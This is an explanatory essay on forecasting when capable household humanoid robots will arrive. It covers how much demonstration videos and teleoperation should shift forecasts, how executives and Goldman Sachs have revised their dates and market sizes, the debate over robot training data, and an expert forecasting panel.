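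On October 28, 2025, the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) presented it as the first humanoid ready for consumers. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal had already tried it. NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher, according to her account, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid 'Robot' Housekeeper* (2025). A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling the robot, and Fortune (2025) reported that it did none of the tasks in that test by itself.

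1X's website describes NEO as autonomous "by default" and offers a remote human expert for any chore the robot does not know (quoted in NeuroLogica Blog, 2025). That description could be accurate even if NEO knew very few chores. 1X planned to deliver the first robots in 2026. Its order page was evidence about adoption, since it suggested that people would soon be able to buy a humanoid, but it provided almost no evidence that a machine could do the housework unaided.

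### What a video leaves out

Most demonstration videos show a success, and viewers rarely learn how many attempts came before it. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one in fifty. Viewers of an unedited clip know that it wasn't spliced together from several attempts, but they still don't know how often the robot succeeds.

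Long recordings are harder to get by luck. A robot that fails with one garment in ten has about a 0.5% chance of folding fifty in a row. Physical Intelligence published time lapses of its 2025 model running for several hours, and these are better evidence of reliability than a one-minute clip if viewers can see the failures.

Time-lapse videos also make it hard to judge speed. The survey milestone requires a robot to fold laundry as fast as a clothing-store employee, but a robot that takes the full 200 seconds allowed for each garment folds only 18 an hour. The time limit can also change the success rate. The robot in *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report* (2025) had a success rate of nearly 90% at folding clothes with no overall time limit, because it could keep flattening the cloth until it found the corners.

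A viewer also needs to know who or what controlled the robot. NeuroLogica Blog's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), based on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes between robots that follow preset instructions, robots that act autonomously and robots that a person steers, all of which can look the same on film.

Teleoperation doesn't make a demonstration worthless, though. When a person steered Mobile ALOHA through a three-course meal, this showed that fairly cheap arms and wheels are good enough for much of the work, and that the missing part is mainly software. NEO's performance was less encouraging about the hardware, since it needed two minutes for a shirt even with a human mind in charge. (The operator's controls may have been partly to blame.)

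Viewers of a robot video have the most trouble judging how familiar the room and objects were to the robot. OpenAI's paper on the cube describes an older project in which the same kind of hand turned a block to match a series of target positions. The software originally averaged 18.8 targets in a row. When the engineers ran the same software on their updated equipment, the average fell to 4.0. They presumed that changes to the hardware and the simulation were responsible. If modest changes in one laboratory can reduce performance that much, a robot that works in its developer's test kitchen may well fail in a different kitchen.

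### From a video to a probability

The forecaster in the earlier example is unsure whether a capable robot has a 20% chance of arriving each year (the fast view) or a 2% chance (the slow view). Suppose that this time the forecaster starts by giving the fast view a 30% probability, and then a company publishes an excellent video of a robot tidying a kitchen.

How far such a video should move a forecast depends on how likely it was under each view. Say it had an 80% chance of appearing if progress is fast and a 50% chance if progress is slow. The forecaster multiplies each view's probability by the chance of the video under that view, which gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for fast progress and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 for slow. The new probability of fast progress is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.35), or about 41%, up from 30%.

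Another viewer starts with the same 30% but thinks slow progress would produce such a good video only 10% of the time. The second product is now 0.07, and the probability of fast progress rises to 77%.

| Chance of the video if progress is slow | Probability of fast progress after seeing it | Median wait for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% (no change) | 17 years |
| 50% | 41% | 12 years |
| 10% | 77% | 4 years |

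Both viewers reason correctly from their assumptions, and they agree about how capable the robot in the video looks. Their median dates differ by more than seven years only because they disagree about what laboratories could film if progress were slow. To resolve this, they need to find out how many attempts the company made, who was controlling the robot and whether it had seen the kitchen before, rather than argue about whether the video is impressive.

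Impressive videos would probably be common even if progress were slow. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The question is really just how long it will take* that researchers at the consultancy McKinsey counted about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids. If each company had a 2% chance of producing a spectacular clip in a given year, through luck and persistence, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. People on social media then share the year's best clip and ignore the other companies.

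Undisclosed teleoperation further raises the chance of seeing such a video even if progress is slow. Suppose slow progress would lead to a genuine video 10% of the time and to one with a hidden operator another 40% of the time. If viewers can't tell the two apart, the chance of seeing either is 50%, and the updated probability should be 41% instead of 77%. After a misleading event, the company's later demonstrations are therefore also weaker evidence, including the honest ones.

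Tesla has had this problem since 2024. In October 2025 Musk wrote that AI, not an operator, controlled an Optimus robot practising martial arts. Two months later, an Optimus at a Miami event knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backward (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*). People online speculated that the robot was copying an operator taking off a headset. Nobody outside Tesla knew what had happened, but the speculation was reasonable because the company had used operators before.

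The absence of a video should change the forecast too. If the first viewer waits a year and no such video appears, the probability of fast progress should fall from 30% to about 15%. For the second viewer, who would have been very impressed by one, it should fall to about 9%. People notice when a video appears, but nothing prompts them to notice a year without one. A forecaster who revises only after seeing videos will therefore move toward earlier dates even if progress is slow.

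Counting the same evidence repeatedly causes a similar error. A year of weekly clips from one company is closer to one piece of evidence than to 52. Five videos, each as informative as the one in the first calculation, would raise the probability from 30% to 82% if they were independent. But if they all show the same robot in the same building, the later ones may add almost nothing.

### Vivid examples and small steps

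A single memorable case can count for too much. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described one reason, the availability heuristic, which is the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. When asked whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

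A robot folding a shirt on camera, like a famous name in a list, is much easier to remember than the failed attempts that nobody filmed. This is an inference from an experiment about lists of names, so we can't tell from it how strongly the effect influences people who work with robots every day and see the failures.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions were typically open for about three months, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time. The researchers repeatedly split the questions in two and measured how people revised their forecasts on one half and how accurate they were on the other, so that the same answers were never used to measure both.

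The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. The Brier score measures accuracy on a scale where zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. People who made frequent, small revisions averaged 0.292, compared with 0.432 for those who made rare, large ones. The typical revision was 20 percentage points in the main sample and 11 among superforecasters, whom the organisers had selected for high accuracy.

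Atanasov and colleagues found that smaller revisions would have made the forecasts worse. When they recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been 30% smaller, the errors grew by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20% to 30% larger reduced the errors by 0.3%. People who made small revisions did well mainly because their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. People who revised often were no better at the start but improved more as news arrived.

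The forecasts also showed a sign of overreaction, moving too much on average by the excess-movement test described earlier. Only the people who changed their forecasts in small steps moved by about the right amount. The two results are compatible, because someone can swing back and forth for weeks and still finish too far from the correct answer.

Applying this to robots requires another inference, because geopolitical news arrives gradually and the questions close within months, whereas a robot forecast may stay open for decades. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, which release their results in a few very informative batches. An independent test of a robot in a hundred unfamiliar homes would be similar to a drug trial result, and a forecaster who responded by moving only two points could be making a serious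 mistake.

The study's most useful lesson for robot forecasters is probably that a good first forecast already allows for the demonstration videos likely to appear, so it needs less correcting later.

### An effect that few have measured

Commentators often say that a particular demonstration has changed expectations about robots, but the effect on forecasts has rarely been measured. Among these five cases, the analysts' reactions to Tesla's event are the closest thing to direct evidence. The three analysts responded differently, but none gave a probability both before and after the event, so Ives, for example, may have revised a forecast by one year or by ten.

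Repeated surveys of AI researchers are too far apart to show much about how a single demonstration affects forecasts. OpenAI's cube video appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the predicted date for the laundry task moved later over that period. The video therefore did not cause a large, lasting shift toward earlier dates, but it might have caused a temporary one that had disappeared by 2022.

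A forecasting platform such as Metaculus could provide much better evidence, because it can record the date of every forecast. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* presents forecasts of employment in manual jobs, with comments from three professional forecasters. One regards humanoids as still experimental because of their cost, speed and limited dexterity. Another points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots. The third expects several companies to be selling competent warehouse robots before 2030. None of the comments mentions a particular demonstration, but one could still have influenced a forecaster who didn't mention it. Without a series of dated probabilities, the comments also can't show whether the forecasts changed at all.

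To test whether forecasters overreact to demonstration videos, a researcher could take a question with a fixed definition and deadline, such as whether a robot will fold laundry in unfamiliar homes by 2030, and compare forecasts from the week before a video's release with those from the week after. A jump in probability that drifted back over the next two months without any bad news would suggest overreaction. One case would prove little, so the researcher would need perhaps twenty videos, chosen by a rule fixed in advance rather than by how much excitement they caused.

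The comparison should include only people who forecast both before and after the video, because a popular clip may attract new forecasters who already think robots are coming soon. The researcher would also want a second question that the video should not affect, such as one about AI and mathematics. If the probabilities for both questions rose in the same week, the cause would more likely be general enthusiasm about AI than anything the robot did.

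### When one demonstration deserves a large revision

Forecasters can be too cautious about videos. Some demonstrations justify a large revision to a forecast because they show a new method succeeding where older methods failed.

When OpenAI's engineers manually chose the simulated variations used to train their cube-solving hand, it averaged at best 1.8 successful steps on the real cube and never got halfway through the sequence. Automatic variation with the same amount of training raised the average to 3.8, and months of further training on a larger scale raised it to 26.8. A 20% success rate matters a great deal to someone who wants to buy the machine, but even one complete success would have been enough to show that simulation can prepare a five-fingered hand for an object this complicated.

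Mobile ALOHA also provided evidence of this kind, though not in its most popular footage. Fu and colleagues added 825 recordings of unrelated tasks, made with robot arms fixed to a table, to the training data for each new task. This raised the robot's success rate from zero to 95% for calling and entering a lift, and from zero to 80% for rinsing a pan. Someone watching a video of the robot entering the lift would not know that it had always failed without the added recordings.

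Within a year, two of the robot designs Physical Intelligence used for π0 were based on Mobile ALOHA. When competing teams spend their own time and money on a method or machine, that is often better evidence of its value than the original demonstration.

A demonstration can justify a large change in a forecaster's confidence in a training method but a much smaller change in the forecast for a household robot. Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 20% chance of working, and puts the probability of a capable household robot by 2035 at 40% if the method works and 25% if it does not. The overall forecast is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 25%, or 28%. If a demonstration then proves that the method works, confidence in it rises from 20% to 100%, but the forecast for the robot rises only from 28% to 40%.

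The same demonstration matters much more to a forecaster who sees the method as the main obstacle. If this forecaster gives the robot a 60% chance once the method works, the demonstration raises the overall forecast from 32% to 60%. The forecasters now disagree about what else a household robot needs. One answer came from OpenAI's Zaremba, who still believed in his team's approach after the company had abandoned it. The hand could learn from endless simulated practice, but he had come to think that starting from large amounts of existing data was about 100 times more efficient, and robotics did not yet have that data.

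## 2025 and 2026: how companies, investors and roboticists changed their dates

By 2025 companies were paying for the data that Zaremba's team had lacked. They hired people to steer robots through household and factory tasks, recorded the movements and trained models on the recordings. The founders and investors behind this work also told the press when they expected capable robots to arrive, often more than once, and most stood to gain if people believed it would be soon.

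### Wang Xingxing's "ChatGPT moment"

The Hangzhou company Unitree makes humanoid robots known for cartwheels and martial arts. Since 2025 its founder and chief executive, Wang Xingxing, has repeatedly told reporters how long he thinks robots will take to reach what he calls their "ChatGPT moment", or something close to it.

| When he spoke | Wait | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A year or two | General abilities for businesses and homes, such as tidying rooms |
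| August 2025 | One to three years, or one to five | Handing a bottle of water to one person in a crowd, in an unfamiliar place |
| April 2026 | Two to three years | Doing 80% of tasks on spoken command in 80% of unfamiliar places |
| August 2026 | Two to three years at the fastest, five to ten at the slowest | Doing about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar home |

Wang changed what he meant by the "ChatGPT moment". *Humanoid robots not ready for their 'ChatGPT moment'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that in June 2025 he used the phrase for adoption, when robots enter workplaces and homes, and said only that this would take a while. His estimate of a year or two applied only to the robots' abilities. Two months later he defined the moment by the bottle of water, which is a test of feasibility.

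Reporters covering a robot conference in Beijing in August 2025 gave different forecasts. The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025) quotes the CEO as feeling "one to three years" away. Yicai's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025) gives a longer range in its title. zhangxinyue (2025) reported three to five years for the ChatGPT moment and one to three for robots that can work by themselves in unfamiliar places. Someone comparing these forecasts with those from 2026 could find a revision of several years or almost none, depending on which 2025 report they used.

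Taken literally, Wang's earliest date moved from 2026 to 2028 in one year. This is probably mostly because the milestone got harder, from handing over a bottle to running errands around a stranger's home, which involves hundreds of tasks. Even a robot that met the harder milestone would fall well short of a finished product, since a household that gave it twenty instructions a day would see it fail four times.

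The last two rows are a fairer comparison, because the milestones are nearly the same. CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026), a one-sentence report from April, reports Wang saying the moment could come within two to three years. In August, he gave that as the fast case and "5 or even 10 years" as the slow case (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wang may have grown less certain in four months, or the April report may have left out his slow case.

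The August answer is more credible because Unitree's chief executive had little to gain financially by saying the breakthrough might be ten years off. The company had just listed its shares, which rose 460% that week. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant quoted in a news report carried by Euronext, called him "notably sober" given the mood around the conference and the listing.

### From factories to the public

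Elon Musk's dates for Tesla's Optimus robot are for different customers, so the later ones don't necessarily revise the earlier ones. In July 2024 he wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in high production for other companies in 2026. By 2026 he was talking about selling to the public, possibly by the end of 2027. The 2027 date appears in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an October 2026 report by MIT Technology Review.

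Musk's dates of 2025, 2026 and 2027 were for different stages of the Optimus rollout, so strictly he never revised any of them. The years alone might suggest a single date slipping by a year every year, as it did with his cars. He announced a later stage before Tesla had finished the earlier ones. In January 2026 he said that only some Optimus robots were doing simple tasks in Tesla's factories. Selling robots to the public should be harder than using them in a factory the company controls, so this slow progress was a good reason to move the public date later. Musk is Tesla's largest shareholder, and making a new promise helps the share price more than correcting an old one.

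Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, went from forecasting adoption to forecasting ability. In March 2025 he told reporters that factories would be using humanoids widely in less than five years. In January 2026, according to Newsroom America, he claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability that same year. The two forecasts are compatible, since factories might need several years to install a machine that already works, so the second does not show that he changed his mind. Nvidia sells the chips that robot companies use to train and run their models, so it profits from their work whether or not the robots succeed.

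### Fifteen tasks in a silver suit

The clearest true revision comes from Benjie Holson, an engineer with less of a commercial stake. He works at Robust AI, a company Rodney Brooks co-founded, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories. In September 2025 Holson published a list of fifteen household challenges for humanoids, ranging from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt, and demonstrated them himself.

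Holson meant the list partly as a forecast. He expected robots to manage some of the easy tasks within two months and most of the others over the following six, and he expected the hardest to take a year to eighteen months. Within about three months, a robot from Physical Intelligence had done 11 of the 15, including washing windows and spreading peanut butter. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* (mid-2026) that he used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now thinks they are at least six years away.

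He had written down his expectations beforehand, so we can roughly check whether he overreacted. Robots first did some of the hardest tasks four to six times sooner than he had predicted. Dividing his 15-year forecast by the same factor would give about three or four years. He divided it by 2.5 instead, giving six years. That seems sensible, because much of the remaining work is in reliability and safety, and the videos provided little evidence about either.

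Another reason to discount the result is that Holson had published the tasks, so a company could train for them by recording hundreds of demonstrations of each one. The 11 successes are strong evidence that engineers can teach a robot almost any chore of this difficulty within weeks, but weaker evidence that a robot can do a chore nobody has taught it. Holson thinks even a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

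Brooks watched the same events and did not bring his dates forward. In July 2026 he complained that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people about. But his milestone is about moving around a cluttered house with steps, while most of Holson's tasks are about using hands, so the two colleagues could agree about every video and still disagree about the date.

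### Goldman Sachs and the year 2035

Goldman Sachs has forecast the 2035 market for humanoid robots three times, and these forecasts are the best record of a financial firm changing its view. The first report, *Humanoid Robots* (November 2022), gives a main estimate of at least $6 billion in 10 to 15 years and a "blue-sky" figure of $154 billion by 2035 if every obstacle disappeared. Electrek (2022) reported that the market could be worth $154 billion and compared it to the market for electric cars.

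In the first increase, in early 2024, Goldman Sachs' *The global market for humanoid robots could reach $38 billion by 2035* (2024) raised the main market forecast more than sixfold. "AI progress surprised us the most," the analysts wrote, adding that manufacturing costs had fallen 40% in a year, compared with the 15% to 20% they had expected. The next increase came around the start of September 2026, when Goldman's Eric Sheridan sent clients an 80-page report, which 龙 describes in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*.

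| Forecast made | Market in 2035 | Robots shipped in 2035 | Revenue per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $6 billion | about 350,000 | about $17,000 |
| Early 2024 | $38 billion | 1.4 million | about $27,000 |
| September 2026 | $138 billion | 6.5 million | about $21,000 |

The last column divides each forecast's revenue by its number of robots. Revenue per robot rose by more than half between the first two forecasts, although the analysts had just found that robots were getting much cheaper to make. Goldman may have changed what it counts as the market. Forecast revenue rose sixfold, but the expected number of robots rose only fourfold, and the rest of the increase came from higher revenue per robot.

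The multiples by which shipment forecasts rose exaggerate how far the dates moved. In the 2024 forecast, shipments reach 256,000 in 2030 and 1.4 million in 2035, growing about 40% a year. They would pass 350,000, the old figure for 2035, around 2031, four years earlier than previously forecast. In the 2026 forecast, shipments reach 890,000 in 2030 and pass 1.4 million in early 2031, again about four years earlier. When a market is growing by 40% or 50% a year, a fourfold increase in a forecast is equivalent to bringing the date forward by about four years.

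Only a small part of the latest increase in Goldman's 2035 forecast came from robots that companies were already selling. Goldman raised its estimate for 2026 from 51,000 robots to 75,000. With its old growth rates, that change alone would have raised the 2035 forecast to about 2.1 million. The other 4.4 million robots come from assuming faster growth, mainly between now and 2030, when Goldman expects shipments to rise by 86% a year instead of 50%. That assumption could be right, but it is the analysts' judgement about the future.

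Goldman's dates for factories may have moved later while its totals went up. In 2022 it thought humanoids could pay for themselves in factories between 2025 and 2028, and in 2024 it moved that window a year earlier. A December 2026 item, 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026), describes a newer Goldman report in which industry and commerce are still testing the robots from 2027 to 2029, and large-scale commercial use begins between 2030 and 2035. This is only a hint of a delay, because the item is an AI-generated summary and a robot paying for itself is a different milestone from finishing a trial. Later dates and higher totals would be compatible if sales started later but then rose faster.

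Other firms' forecasts differ from one another far more than Goldman's has changed since 2024. Interact Analysis, a market research company, expects humanoid robot revenue of $15 billion in 2035, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* (2026). The consultancy Roland Berger's central estimate is twenty times as high, at $300 billion, and its optimistic case is $750 billion (Humanoid.guide's *Roland Berger projects $750 billion humanoid market by 2035* repeats the figures from another site). All these firms sell advice to potential robot investors, and Goldman also earns fees when companies raise money. That gives them a motive to keep clients interested, although Interact's low figure shows that this motive doesn't always lead to a high forecast.

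### When the money arrives first

Investment in robots is easier to measure than their ability, but more investment does not necessarily mean that robots have become more capable. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off because companies would struggle to find a product that customers wanted. Instead, it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025.

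State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* accepts that the prediction failed but maintains that its doubts about the product may still prove right. Investors put in money without waiting for customers, on the chance that general-purpose robots would become a huge business. Figure alone raised more than $1 billion of the total at a valuation of $39 billion, fifteen times its value nineteen months earlier. Without that deal the total would have been about $2 billion, so a few people's enthusiasm accounts for much of the apparent change in opinion.

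The doubling of investment is therefore very weak evidence of what robots could do in 2025. It has some bearing on what they will do later, because money buys training data. Wang Xiaogang, the chairman of ACE Robotics, predicted in March 2026 at the Boao Forum, a business conference in China, that a tipping point would come by 2027 as the stock of robot data grew from 100,000 hours to 10 million (Caixin, *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market*, 2026).

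If people recorded all the new data by steering robots at $20 an hour, ten million hours would take about 5,000 operators a year and cost roughly $200 million in wages, which the industry can easily afford. Holson estimates that each step toward a more general robot takes about ten times as much data. The next step would cost about $2 billion, and the one after that $20 billion, several times what investors put into humanoids in 2025. A home robot could be four years away or fifteen, depending on whether it needs one more of these steps or three, and on whether someone finds a cheaper source of data.

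### The case for more data

The early dates depend on an analogy with language models, which became more general as companies trained bigger models on more text. Many robot developers expect the same to happen with recordings of physical work, but both camps agree that robots still have much less data to learn from. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one of Meta's language models with about a million recorded episodes in Open X-Embodiment, a large shared collection of robot data. The units don't match, since one episode contains many images and movements. In Goldman Sachs' *South Korea's Growing Role in Humanoid Robot Development* (2026), the analyst Do Hyoung Kim calls the scarcity of robot training data "the bottleneck".

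If data is the main obstacle, forecasting becomes easier, because collecting data takes money and time. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median date for robots that run a household by themselves was about 2030. He is unusual in giving a median, but he has not published a series of dates that would show how his view has changed. His company raises money on the premise that the approach will work.

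Its best evidence came in April 2026. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes one model that matches the success rates of the company's specialised models at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The researchers trained it on recordings from many kinds of robot, videos of people and robots' own failed attempts. Training on failures would normally teach a robot bad habits, so they labelled each recording with how fast and how well the robot had done the job. This let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. When the robot is working, the researchers ask the model to do the job well. The labelling makes a lot of cheap data usable, which weakens the cost calculation above.

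The researchers then tried tasks they had collected no demonstrations for. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used several of these coaching sessions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and after that the robot could work without the coach.

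To see how new the task was, Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, as well as related recordings in a public dataset. According to Newsroom America's summary, MIT Technology Review suggests that this data may explain the result. Physical Intelligence counts the result in the model's favour because the episodes looked quite different from the task. Both readings are reasonable. People also learn to use new appliances by recalling similar ones, but if a robot needs two relevant examples for every kitchen gadget, someone still has to record them.

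The laundry result is more impressive. Physical Intelligence's model folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms in 80% of attempts, according to The Decoder, even though the company had no recordings of those arms folding clothes. People with an average of 375 hours' experience steering other robots did about as well on their first try with these arms. The model's training data included plenty of folding by a smaller robot, so it transferred a familiar task to a new body rather than learning a new task. This still matters for forecasts because it suggests that a company can reuse old data when it builds a new machine.

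The research group Epoch AI is more cautious about the field as a whole. It finds that robots can reliably pick thousands of types of object in warehouses, which are stable and can be designed around the robots, but that researchers have rarely shown robots applying their skills in new settings.

### Touch, and the right way to learn

Brooks argued in a September 2025 essay that the companies are collecting the wrong data. Today's humanoids won't learn to be dexterous from video, he wrote, because much of what hands do depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and nobody has a good way to record what they detect, let alone millions of hours of it. In an experiment he described, a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to light a match. In February 2026 he dismissed Musk's vision of humanoid assistants as "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026,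 *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

His experience deserves weight because he has built humanoids since 1992, and his company Rethink Robotics sold thousands of them for use in factories. He also has a stake in the outcome, since Robust AI's wheeled machines compete with humanoids for customers and investment.

Physical Intelligence answers the argument about touch with robots that have no force sensors. Cameras on their wrists record the rubber fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model infers from the images how hard the robot is pressing. Holson had included turning a key and spreading peanut butter in his challenges because he thought they needed a sense of force, and he was wrong. The person with numbed fingers did eventually light the match, which can also support Physical Intelligence's side. But that person had years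 of practice with a working sense of touch, and cameras can't guide a hand reaching into a dark cupboard or finding keys in a pocket. Holson regards the question as open.

Yann LeCun, who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, objects to the learning method itself. At Davos in January 2026, he said that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make the robots smart enough to be useful. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that is pursuing a different method, so he too would benefit if people believed him.

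Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* quotes one of his arguments, an estimate that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. The estimate is based on about 16,000 waking hours at roughly 20 megabytes per second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁵ bytes. The text used to train a large model comes to about 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

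The number of hours already collected supports LeCun's argument more than it supports collecting more data. By Wang Xiaogang's figure, the industry had 100,000 hours of robot data in early 2026, six times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, yet four-year-olds cope with unfamiliar kitchens much better than robots do. Either children learn far more from each hour, which suggests that the robots' method is poor, or evolution gave children a head start that robots must make up for with extra data, as Moravec would have said. Nobody knows how much of the difference each explanation accounts for, and an optimist can point out that language models became very capable even though they also learn less from each word than children do.

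Some people who doubt the industry's reliance on more data still give early dates. Unitree's Wang Xingxing complained at a conference in August 2025 that the industry paid too much attention to data and too little to the design of its models. At the same conference he talked of one to three years, so he apparently expected someone to find a better design soon. His company's strength is hardware, so he loses nothing by blaming the software. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, calls the reliance on more data "fundamentally flawed" and thinks robots will need ten years to do useful work in homes.

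Brooks gave a more general warning in November 2026, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*. He recalls that steam engines transformed one industry after another for nearly two centuries, then turned out to be unsuitable for aeroplanes. Today's learning methods may also reach a limit, he writes, and nobody knows when. This is a good reason for a forecast to give some probability to very late dates. It doesn't help much in choosing the median date, because the same warning was just as true of neural networks in 2015, before most of their successes.

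A company could test this better by training the same model on one, ten and a hundred units of data and reporting the success rate each time in homes new to the robot. If the rate climbed steadily toward 99%, Levine's date would look reasonable. If it levelled off at 80%, LeCun and Hurst would have a much stronger case, and more money would not make capable robots arrive much sooner.

### The spread in late 2026

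Lined up by date, the forecasts in circulation at the end of 2026 seem hopelessly far apart.

| Forecaster | Company's business | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chips for robots | Human-level ability | 2026 |
| Wang Xiaogang | Robots | A "tipping point" | By 2027 |
| Elon Musk | Cars and robots | Optimus on sale to the public | Possibly by the end of 2027 |
| Wang Xingxing | Humanoids | About 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar home | 2028 to 2029 at the fastest, 2031 to 2036 at the slowest |
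| Sergey Levine | Robot models | Running a household unaided | About 2030 (median) |
| Chen Jianyu | Humanoids | Commercial viability | 2031 to 2036 |
| Benjie Holson | Wheeled warehouse robots | Home robots | 2032 or later |
| Jonathan Hurst | Warehouse humanoids | Useful work in homes | About 2036 |
| Shao Hao | Smartphones | A major breakthrough | About 2036 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. The three earliest dates are for a loosely defined ability, a tipping point and a sale, and a company can sell a robot that does very little. The forecasts that specify work in a home range from 2028 to 2036, which is still wide but closer to an ordinary disagreement among experts.

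People who sell robots don't always predict that capable ones will arrive soon. Chen, who founded the humanoid maker Robot Era, said at Boao that robots were not yet reliable enough for industry and could not cope with homes they had not trained in. Hurst's company, Agility, listed its shares in November 2026, and Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects its quarterly reports to give outsiders their first regular figures on demand for humanoids. Agility's robots move bins in warehouses, though, so a late date for homes does the company no harm and might even steer investors away from rivals that are aiming at homes first.

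Academic roboticists see rapid progress but also much work left to do. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026) in November, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin describes a sudden improvement in the humanoids at RoboCup, an annual robot football tournament that drew 55 humanoid teams in 2026. The robots fall over less, and most now walk using software trained in simulation. But he says a humanoid fit to replace a person is "absolutely not" available today. He also thinks humanoids are rarely the right choice for a job, because a wheeled base is steadier and much simpler to control. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol would prefer several specialised robots working together.

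If they are right about the robot's shape, a capable home robot could arrive in 2032 on wheels, as Holson would prefer, and Goldman's count of humanoids would not include it.

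## 2025 and 2026: panels that question the same experts again

The founders, investors and roboticists who gave those dates seldom forecast exactly the same milestone twice. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began a project that avoids this problem. About once a month, it sends precisely worded questions about AI to a fixed group of people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It plans to continue for at least three years.

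*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three rounds, or waves. The 339 experts who completed at least one wave include 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Roboticists are not one of the groups, so many of the experts are probably answering questions about robots from outside the field.

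Each wave has five or six questions. When the answer is a quantity, panellists usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. These numbers show the spread of each forecast, which most public robot forecasts leave out. Panellists also explain their reasoning in writing. Experts earn about $167 per wave, with prizes for accurate forecasts and for good explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves and the median superforecaster spent 90, while the surveys of AI researchers took 12 to 15 minutes.

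About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's lists took part. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about the dangers of AI, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave the under-represented groups more weight to correct for this, and their results barely changed. Weighting can only correct for traits the researchers recorded, though, and they didn't record experts' general enthusiasm for AI.

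The four groups of experts gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. A survey's median can move when the mix of respondents changes, even if no one changes their mind, but these results suggest that having more economists and fewer computer scientists in a later wave would probably not shift the forecasts much.

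### What a second answer adds

Unlike a survey that draws a new sample each time, a matched panel shows which experts changed their forecasts and in which direction. It can also detect much smaller changes in the average forecast.

Surveying the same people twice can measure a change in their forecasts more precisely than surveying new people each time. Suppose people's estimates of the wait for a home robot have a standard deviation of ten years. If a researcher surveys 200 people one year and 200 others the next, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10 × √(2/200), or one year. A real shift of one year would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. If the same 200 people answer both times, and their two answers have a correlation of 0.8 because those who expect a long wait mostly still expect one, the standard error of the change falls to 10 × √(2 × 0.2/200),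 or about 0.45 years. A researcher using new samples would need 1,000 people each time to match that precision.

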